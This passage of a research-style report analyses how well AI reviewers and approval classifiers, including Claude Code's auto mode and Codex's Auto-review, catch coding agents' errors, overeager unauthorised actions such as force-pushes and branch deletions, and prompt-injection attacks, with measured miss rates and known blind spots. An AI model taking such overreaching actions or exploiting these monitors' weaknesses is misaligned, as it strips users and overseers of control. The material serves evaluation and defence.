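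(Song calculated F1 for each session and then averaged, so the last column doesn't follow exactly from the other two.)

### Why a second look in the same session did worse

Precision fell from 26.2% for a single review in the same session to 21.0% for a second one. Song attributes this to the model trying harder and producing noise. The second prompt encouraged this with a warning that something may have been missed and an instruction to focus on parts the model hadn't pointed out before. A model that had already reported the obvious errors then had to find others or report nothing new.

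But the second list was about as long as the first, with 5.5 findings per artifact compared with 5.6. Of these, 1.1 matched a planted error, compared with 1.4 in the first list. Song probably scored the second list on its own. If so, precision and recall would both fall for a model that followed the instruction and left out errors it had already reported, even if its judgement was no worse. A developer who kept both lists wouldn't lose the earlier findings.

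The second review scored significantly lower than the artifact-only review in a fresh session, and this result held after the later corrections. However, language confounds the comparison, because the same-session reviews were in Korean and the fresh-session reviews were largely in English.

In *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), Song tried further review rounds in separate sessions, this time counting the findings from both rounds. One review found 2.64 planted errors per artifact and raised 5.23 false alarms. After an exchange of questions and answers, a second round brought the totals to 3.03 errors and 8.47 false alarms. Recall rose from 53% to 61%, but precision fell from 30% to 20%. Some of that fall comes from counting repeated reports of the same error against the reviewer. Without the repeats, precision would still fall from about 34% to 26%, because most of the added findings were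 wrong. In an approval step, false alarms like these would block sound calls.

### The reanalysis

Song re-examined the records for *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a cross-model study from October. In one run of the single same-session review, 92% of the finding descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Song couldn't confirm that these descriptions were unedited model output and excluded the run.

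The excluded run had an F1 of 19.4%. Without it, the average F1 for same-session review rose from 24.5% to 27.1%, compared with 28.6% for the artifact-only review in a fresh session. Song then averaged the scores for each artifact, compared the 30 pairs, and found no significant difference (p = 0.26). With the doubtful run included, p was 0.021 before correction for multiple comparisons.

Another weakness of the original claim was that it relied on the first of the three runs. The fresh session led by 37.2% to 25.7% in that run, but by only 28.6% to 25.0% in the second.

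This doesn't show that the two kinds of review are equally good. The comparison also changes two things at once, because the fresh reviewer saw neither the conversation nor the request. The fresh session with the request comes closest to removing only the conversation, and its F1 was lower than the same-session review's (23.8% against 27.1%), but Song didn't test that difference. The matching program compared findings with Korean descriptions, so it may have missed some correct findings in the English reviews. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect a fresh context alone to make a single review much better.

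### A second model, or a stronger one?

For the cross-model study, Song had GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash review the same artifacts in fresh sessions, with and without the request. Including the earlier reviews, there were 900 sessions. The table shows F1 scores, with Claude's fresh-session results for comparison.

| Reviewer | With the request | Artifact only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (the author) | 23.8% | 28.6% |
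| GPT-5.4 | 32.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.8% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.0% | 27.0% |

GPT-5.4 scored highest, but neither of its results differed significantly from Claude's artifact-only review. Gemini Flash did no better than Claude. Every reviewer except GPT-5.4 scored higher when it couldn't see the request, but Song didn't test the differences for the other companies' models. Flash's gain shrinks from 3.0 points to 0.9 if failed sessions count as reviews with no findings.

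Two reviewers can find different errors even when their overall scores are similar. In the first run, Claude found 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common, so together they found 85 (56.7%). Two Claude reviews combined found 64 (42.7%). The difference of 14 percentage points was statistically significant.

But two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair. On the 29 artifacts without a failed session, they found 76 of 145 errors, compared with 82 for the mixed pair, a difference of 4.1 percentage points that was not significant (95% interval −2.1 to 10.3). Much of the gain over two Claude reviews may have come from using a stronger reviewer. These totals exclude false alarms, which also add up when a developer combines two lists. In older public data from another benchmark, Song found that replacing one of two same-model reviews with a different model's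 raised the share of errors found by only 0.5 percentage points, with an interval that included zero.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) more clearly separates the effect of using a different model as reviewer from the effect of using a stronger one. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming problems. Each model then reviewed both sets of solutions without running them, and returned either the original program or a corrected one.

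| Author | Draft correct | After review by the same model | After review by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |

Only one of the two mixed pairs improved, so a different perspective was not enough by itself. Claude fixed 26 of GPT-5.5's programs and broke 5, while GPT-5.5 fixed 3 of Claude's and broke 13. Some of Claude's fixes may have been new solutions, because reviewers could rewrite the program. Even after Claude's review, GPT-5.5's drafts did slightly worse than Claude's own.

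GPT-5.5 also fixed 21 of its own programs and broke 6, so review by the same model can be useful. Xiang and colleagues didn't compare this with asking GPT-5.5 to solve each problem again, which might have helped as much.

A larger study gives more support to choosing a different model. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared 37 models as solvers and reviewers on nine sets of problems. They measured

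verifier gain = (share of accepted answers that are correct) − (share of all answers that are correct).

If 60% of a solver's answers are correct, and 75% of the answers the reviewer accepts are correct, the gain in accuracy is 15 points. Gains were largest when the reviewer came from a different model family and smallest when a model reviewed its own answers. Reviewers also accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own.

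Some of this advantage may depend on which models the reviewers were checking. A strong model has little room to improve its own answers, but more room to improve a weaker family's. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which used difficult maths problems, all three reviewers found the weaker model's errors easier to catch. GPT-5 was worst at catching errors in Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers, not its own. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, couldn't identify errors in the stronger models' answers at all. A developer should therefore prefer a different reviewer of similar or greater ability, and test it on the agent's actual mistakes.

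### What a fresh reviewer loses

Reviewing only the artifact works for catching contradictions within a tutorial, but it may be useless for checking a tool call. A fresh reviewer given only the branch-deletion command from the earlier example would not see the user's request, the colleague's recent commit, or an instruction from ten turns ago such as "leave the server alone."

A cleared context also loses the record of what has already failed. In one experiment in *A-ProS* (2026), GPT-5 and DeepSeek revised programs after feedback. When the harness cleared the conversation before each revision, 41.8% of revisions led to the same type of failure as the previous attempt, compared with 11.8% when it kept the history. The experiment tested revision rather than review, but an agent whose call has been blocked is in a similar position.

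A developer can start a new conversation without discarding all this. The harness can pass on the user's words, the call and the relevant tool results, and leave out the agent's arguments for the action. Deployed coding products differ in what they include. *VeriHarness* (2026) argues that even the same model can benefit from a separate context if it uses that context to test one specific claim, for instance by looking up a source or repeating a calculation. Before deciding on the branch deletion, the reviewer could list the latest commits again.

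### Planted errors and tool calls

Song's reviewers had to find as many faults as they could in a text, while a reviewer of a tool call has to decide whether one action may run. Every text contained five planted errors, so the experiment couldn't measure how often a reviewer would reject sound work. Reporting a real fault that hadn't been planted also lowered a reviewer's precision score. Most importantly, a tool call's fault may not be visible in its text.

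As with GPT-4's Blocksworld plans, planted errors can be easier to find than real ones. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had twelve models review hardware design code. On the same 42 designs, they missed 28 of 504 real bugs, which language models had introduced, but only 9 of 504 planted ones. They also rejected about 22% of the correct versions, an error that Song's design couldn't have revealed.

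### How correlated misses limit a second reviewer

Different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 87% agreement on wrong answers. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

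Asking the same model again may add even less when it gives only a verdict. Mahmud sampled three models five times on each hardware module, and each model's five verdicts all agreed on 93% to 94% of the modules.

Song's data show the same problem between Claude and GPT-5.4. In the first run, GPT-5.4 missed 57% of all the planted errors but 69% of those that Claude had missed. Some errors may be hard for any reviewer, but whatever the cause, the second review catches fewer of the errors Claude missed than GPT-5.4's overall detection rate would suggest.

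In an invented example, an agent proposes 100 bad tool calls, and two reviewers each approve 20 of them. The harness runs a call only if both approve, so

bad calls that run = 100 × P(first approves) × P(second approves | first approved).

| Relation between the reviewers' misses | Second reviewer's approval rate for the 20 bad calls the first approved | Bad calls that run |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 4 |
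| Partly shared | 60% | 12 |
| Nearly identical | 95% | 19 |

The second reviewer has the same false approval rate, 20%, in every row, so a developer who tested it alone wouldn't see the difference between rows. A second reviewer can also block sound calls that the first would have approved. If the misses are partly shared, a single stronger reviewer that approved only 10 of the 100 bad calls would do better than the pair and need one review per call instead of two.

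## Separate approval of actions in Claude Code and Codex

In spring 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both let their coding agents work longer without stopping for a person's permission. Each company moved most approvals to a separate model call, a feature named auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code and Auto-review in OpenAI's Codex. The reviewer doesn't continue the agent's conversation, but it may be the same model or a closely related one, so it can still share the agent's mistaken beliefs.

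The companies measured their own products, and their figures are evidence about approval, not about self-preference.

### Which actions Claude Code reviews

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced the feature on 24 March. As Anthropic described it at the time, Claude Code sorts actions into three tiers:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and searches, run without review. So do actions that the user has allowed in the settings. But auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as one for every Python command, because the reviewer would otherwise never see some of the most dangerous calls.
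2. Edits to files inside the project also run without review, since the developer can inspect them later through version control.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. At launch the classifier was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a fixed set of instructions.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter, instructed to block when in doubt, gives a one-word verdict. If the filter allows a call, the call runs; otherwise, the model reads the same material again, reasons step by step and gives the final verdict. Most calls pass the filter, so only a few need step-by-step reasoning.

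When the classifier blocks a call, Claude Code tells the agent to look for a safer route instead of working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops the agent and defers to the user.

### Why the classifier doesn't see the agent's reasons

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so neither the agent's arguments for an action nor instructions planted in tool results can influence it. A separate program scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look hostile.

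Anthropic also tested adding the agent's messages and the tool results to what the classifier sees. This made the classifier worse on a set of overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes further than the user would approve. Anthropic suspects that the shorter record is easier to read and leaves the agent less room to influence the verdict. However, it gives no figures for this comparison, and it added both kinds of material together, so the agent's reasons alone may not explain the drop.

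Removing the user's messages as well produced the lowest false approval rate. But that version blocked actions that users had plainly asked for, because their requests were not in its input.

### Error rates at launch

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first came from its employees' ordinary use of Claude Code. The second contained real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The third contained artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere.

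| Test set | Error counted | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls | Sound calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions approved | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Dangerous actions approved | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removed about 95% of the filter's false alarms, which makes the product usable. It also allowed dangerous actions that the filter had caught. For overeager actions, these errors account for about 10 percentage points of the 17% miss rate.

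The 17% is the most relevant figure for an agent that exceeds its instructions, but it is imprecise. It corresponds most closely to 9 of the 52 actions, which gives a 95% interval from about 8% to 30%. (The count is an inference. The filter's 6.6% doesn't match any whole number out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.)

The interval covers only chance variation. Anthropic used the same test set to tune the filter and to choose the classifier's input, which probably makes the result somewhat better than it would be on new cases. The set also leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder for a model to catch too.

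### Mistaking related words for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user says "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes), and the agent force-pushes, which overwrites the branch's history on the server. That request did not authorise overwriting history. In other cases the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that as permission for the new one.

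The classifier's verdict depends on what the action does and on what the user wrote, so it isn't approving actions indiscriminately. It finds a sign of consent but doesn't check what that consent covers. Anthropic says it has tried to fix this by rewriting the instructions, but that every fix so far has done more harm than good.

The real incident behind the branch-deletion example involved a similar request, "clean up old branches". Anthropic says that auto mode would block the deletion, because the request was vague, the action was irreversible and the user may have meant only local branches. This fits the classifier's instructions, which tell it to treat whatever the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. But the request is no vaguer than "clean up the PR", so the classifier may not block the deletion every time.

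### What Codex reviews

Codex normally runs commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files they can change and whether they can reach the network. The agent can work freely inside the sandbox but needs approval to go beyond it. With Auto-review on, approval requests go to a second Codex agent instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) argues for separating the roles because an agent under pressure to finish a task may treat an approval rule as one more obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run. At release, the reviewer used GPT-5.4 Thinking with a low reasoning setting.

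OpenAI made nearly the opposite choice from Anthropic about what evidence to show the reviewer. According to its product documentation, *Auto-review*, the reviewer usually sees the user's messages, the relevant tool calls and their outputs, and the updates that the agent has shown the user. It doesn't see the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks to fill gaps, though it rarely does.

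This would be an advantage for the branch deletion. Contacting the server requires network access, so the request would normally reach the Codex reviewer. The reviewer could see in the branch listing that a colleague had committed yesterday, while Claude Code's classifier would have to decide from the user's words and the command. However, the Codex reviewer might also read an update in which the agent confidently describes every branch as stale. Anthropic's test doesn't show which design is better for Codex, because the products use different models and send different actions to review.

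### Following 10,000 actions through Codex

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the system with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

| Stage | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Sent to Auto-review | 720 |
| Approved | 713 |
| Denied | 7 |
| Denied, then continued by a safer route | 4 |
| Denied, then stopped to ask the user | 3 |

All 720 requests would have interrupted someone under manual approval, but only three did with Auto-review, which is roughly the 200-fold reduction that OpenAI advertises. OpenAI also reports an "effective approval rate" of 99.93%, which includes the 9,280 actions that no reviewer saw. Among reviewed actions, the rate was 99.0% (713 of 720).

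The snapshot doesn't show whether the seven denials were right. In a separate sample from March, Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. At that rate, it would deny six or seven of 720 requests even if users would have approved them all, so all seven denials could be false alarms. The counts would be the same if all seven denied actions were dangerous and another seven dangerous actions were among the 713 approvals, which would be a false approval rate of 50%.

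### Why the Codex rates don't combine

To test safety, Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases of overeager behaviour, including unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. Auto-review denied 90.3% of them, so its false approval rate was 9.7%. Subtracting this rate from the 99.1% would give an apparent discrimination of 0.991 − 0.097 = 0.89.

That calculation assumes that the two samples differ only in whether the actions are sound. Here the approvals come from real work and the denials from cases that someone generated to be dangerous. A reviewer might separate them by signs that real mistakes lack, such as an unusually obvious conflict with the request. Anthropic's results show how much the choice of bad cases matters, since its classifier approved 5.7% of synthetic data leaks but 17% of real overeager actions. (The two sets also contain different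 kinds of danger.)

A user's approval doesn't prove that a request was sound. If people approve commands without reading them, a reviewer that agrees with them 99.1% of the time has repeated some of their mistakes. The sample also left out the requests that users refused, where comparing the reviewer with human judgement would have been most informative.

Even with two accurate error rates, OpenAI couldn't tell how many of the 713 approved actions were dangerous. It would need to know how many of the 720 requests were dangerous and how often Auto-review approves dangerous requests like those.

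In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. OpenAI's figures for these attacks also depend on what counts as a bad case. Auto-review denied 99.3% of synthetic attacks that tried to run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletions and data tampering, the rate fell to 90.2%. They say that most of the extra misses were not serious and that researchers often agreed with the approval. They also found that deliberate attempts to defeat Auto-review could mislead it, and they warn against treating it as a guarantee of security.

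### Independent tests with harder cases

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on 128 server administration tasks in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. The user's goal was always clear, but the request left open exactly what the agent could change, how far the effects could spread or how risky the change was. The researchers compared each of the agents' 253 actions that changed something with a record of what the user had authorised.

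Auto mode let through 81.0% of the unauthorised actions (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%), partly because 36.8% of all the actions were second-tier edits inside the project, which the classifier never reviews. But the classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it did review. It approved 68.1% of the authorised ones and 70.3% of the unauthorised ones, so its discrimination was about −0.02, or practically zero.

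Ji and colleagues say that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous tasks. That is fair, and ordinary work surely contains fewer of them. But a developer most needs the reviewer in ambiguous cases like these, and here its verdicts carried almost no information about whether the user had authorised the action.

Wu and colleagues tested Caper, a system that gives the reviewer information missing from a command's text. Caper saves a copy of the agent's working environment, runs the command with the network switched off, and gives the reviewer a short report of what happened. It keeps the changes if the reviewer approves and otherwise restores the saved copy.

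Wu and colleagues tested six existing systems, including auto mode, on tasks that hid a harmful tool behind an innocent command. Those systems caused harm in 35.3% to 94.1% of tasks. Caper did so in 7.8% and blocked only 1.0% of the safe versions of the tasks. When Caper replaced the built-in classifier in Claude Code, the harm rate was 6.9%. Both Caper and auto mode used GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewing model, so the result doesn't measure Anthropic's product as sold. But because the model was the same, the gap between the two is more likely due to the evidence the reviewer received than to its ability.

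Caper cuts off the network during a trial run because it can't undo what happens on another machine. A command to delete remote branches would therefore fail in the trial, and the reviewer would learn only that the command had tried to reach the server.

### Comparison with human approval

In March, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August, when the company made auto mode the default on several subscription plans, the figure was the 97% discussed earlier. That rate doesn't measure how many bad commands people catch. Anthropic also reported that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they don't accept everything. But people may reject a plan because they want a different design, and it is easier to judge whether they want a design than whether a shell command is safe.

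For more direct evidence, Anthropic ran auto mode on the dangerous commands from its experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Anthropic reports the totals and the number of disagreements, and subtraction gives the other entries.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode's false approval rate was 11%, and the testers' was 86%. The table also shows that a second check by these testers would have added little. They blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed (5%), compared with 15% of those it blocked. So the two reviewers' misses overlapped, as they do for pairs of models.

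The testers knew that Anthropic's research vendor was evaluating them, but not what it was measuring. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline is consistent with frequent prompts wearing people out.

The experiment is good evidence that inattentive people approve dangerous commands and that auto mode catches many of those commands. It is weaker evidence about careful developers, or about cases that are hard for auto mode to classify. The inserted commands were clearly dangerous and probably had little to do with what the tester had asked for, so there was little in the tester's messages that the classifier could mistake for consent. The reported comparison also doesn't include false rejection rates, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

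Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto-mode sessions. Anthropic didn't assign users to a mode at random, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode.

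For many users, the realistic alternative to auto mode is even less review. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff had allowed every command beginning with "python". Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

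### Changes since the launch figures

The error rates from spring describe older versions of both products. Over the summer, Anthropic had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attack the classifier with synthetic cases. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, and its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, Claude Code now runs `git status` itself and shows the classifier whether there is any work to lose. This gives the classifier a fact about the system without exposing it to everything the agent has read.

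Anthropic's current documentation lists Claude Sonnet 5 as the default classifier and auto mode as the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. It also describes a stricter standard for consent, under which the user must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, "you can force-push" is not enough unless the user also names the branch. An approval normally covers one action. If the conversation doesn't make clear which files a recursive deletion would remove, the classifier may block the command until the agent writes out the exact path.

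Other rules have become looser. In March the default rules blocked direct pushes to a project's main branch, but the current ones allow them unless another rule applies. These changes could move the false approval rate in either direction, so the 17% may not apply to the current version.

Anthropic's August post includes a prompt-injection test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, with 72 scenarios and ten attempts at each. Attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, and never against three Claude models with auto mode. But the test used the old version of Auto-review, and OpenAI had released a new one shortly before the post appeared.

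The result also reflects differences between the agents more than differences between the reviewers. With no approval step, attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.09% on average against the Claude models. Auto-review stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but auto mode had very few such attacks to stop.
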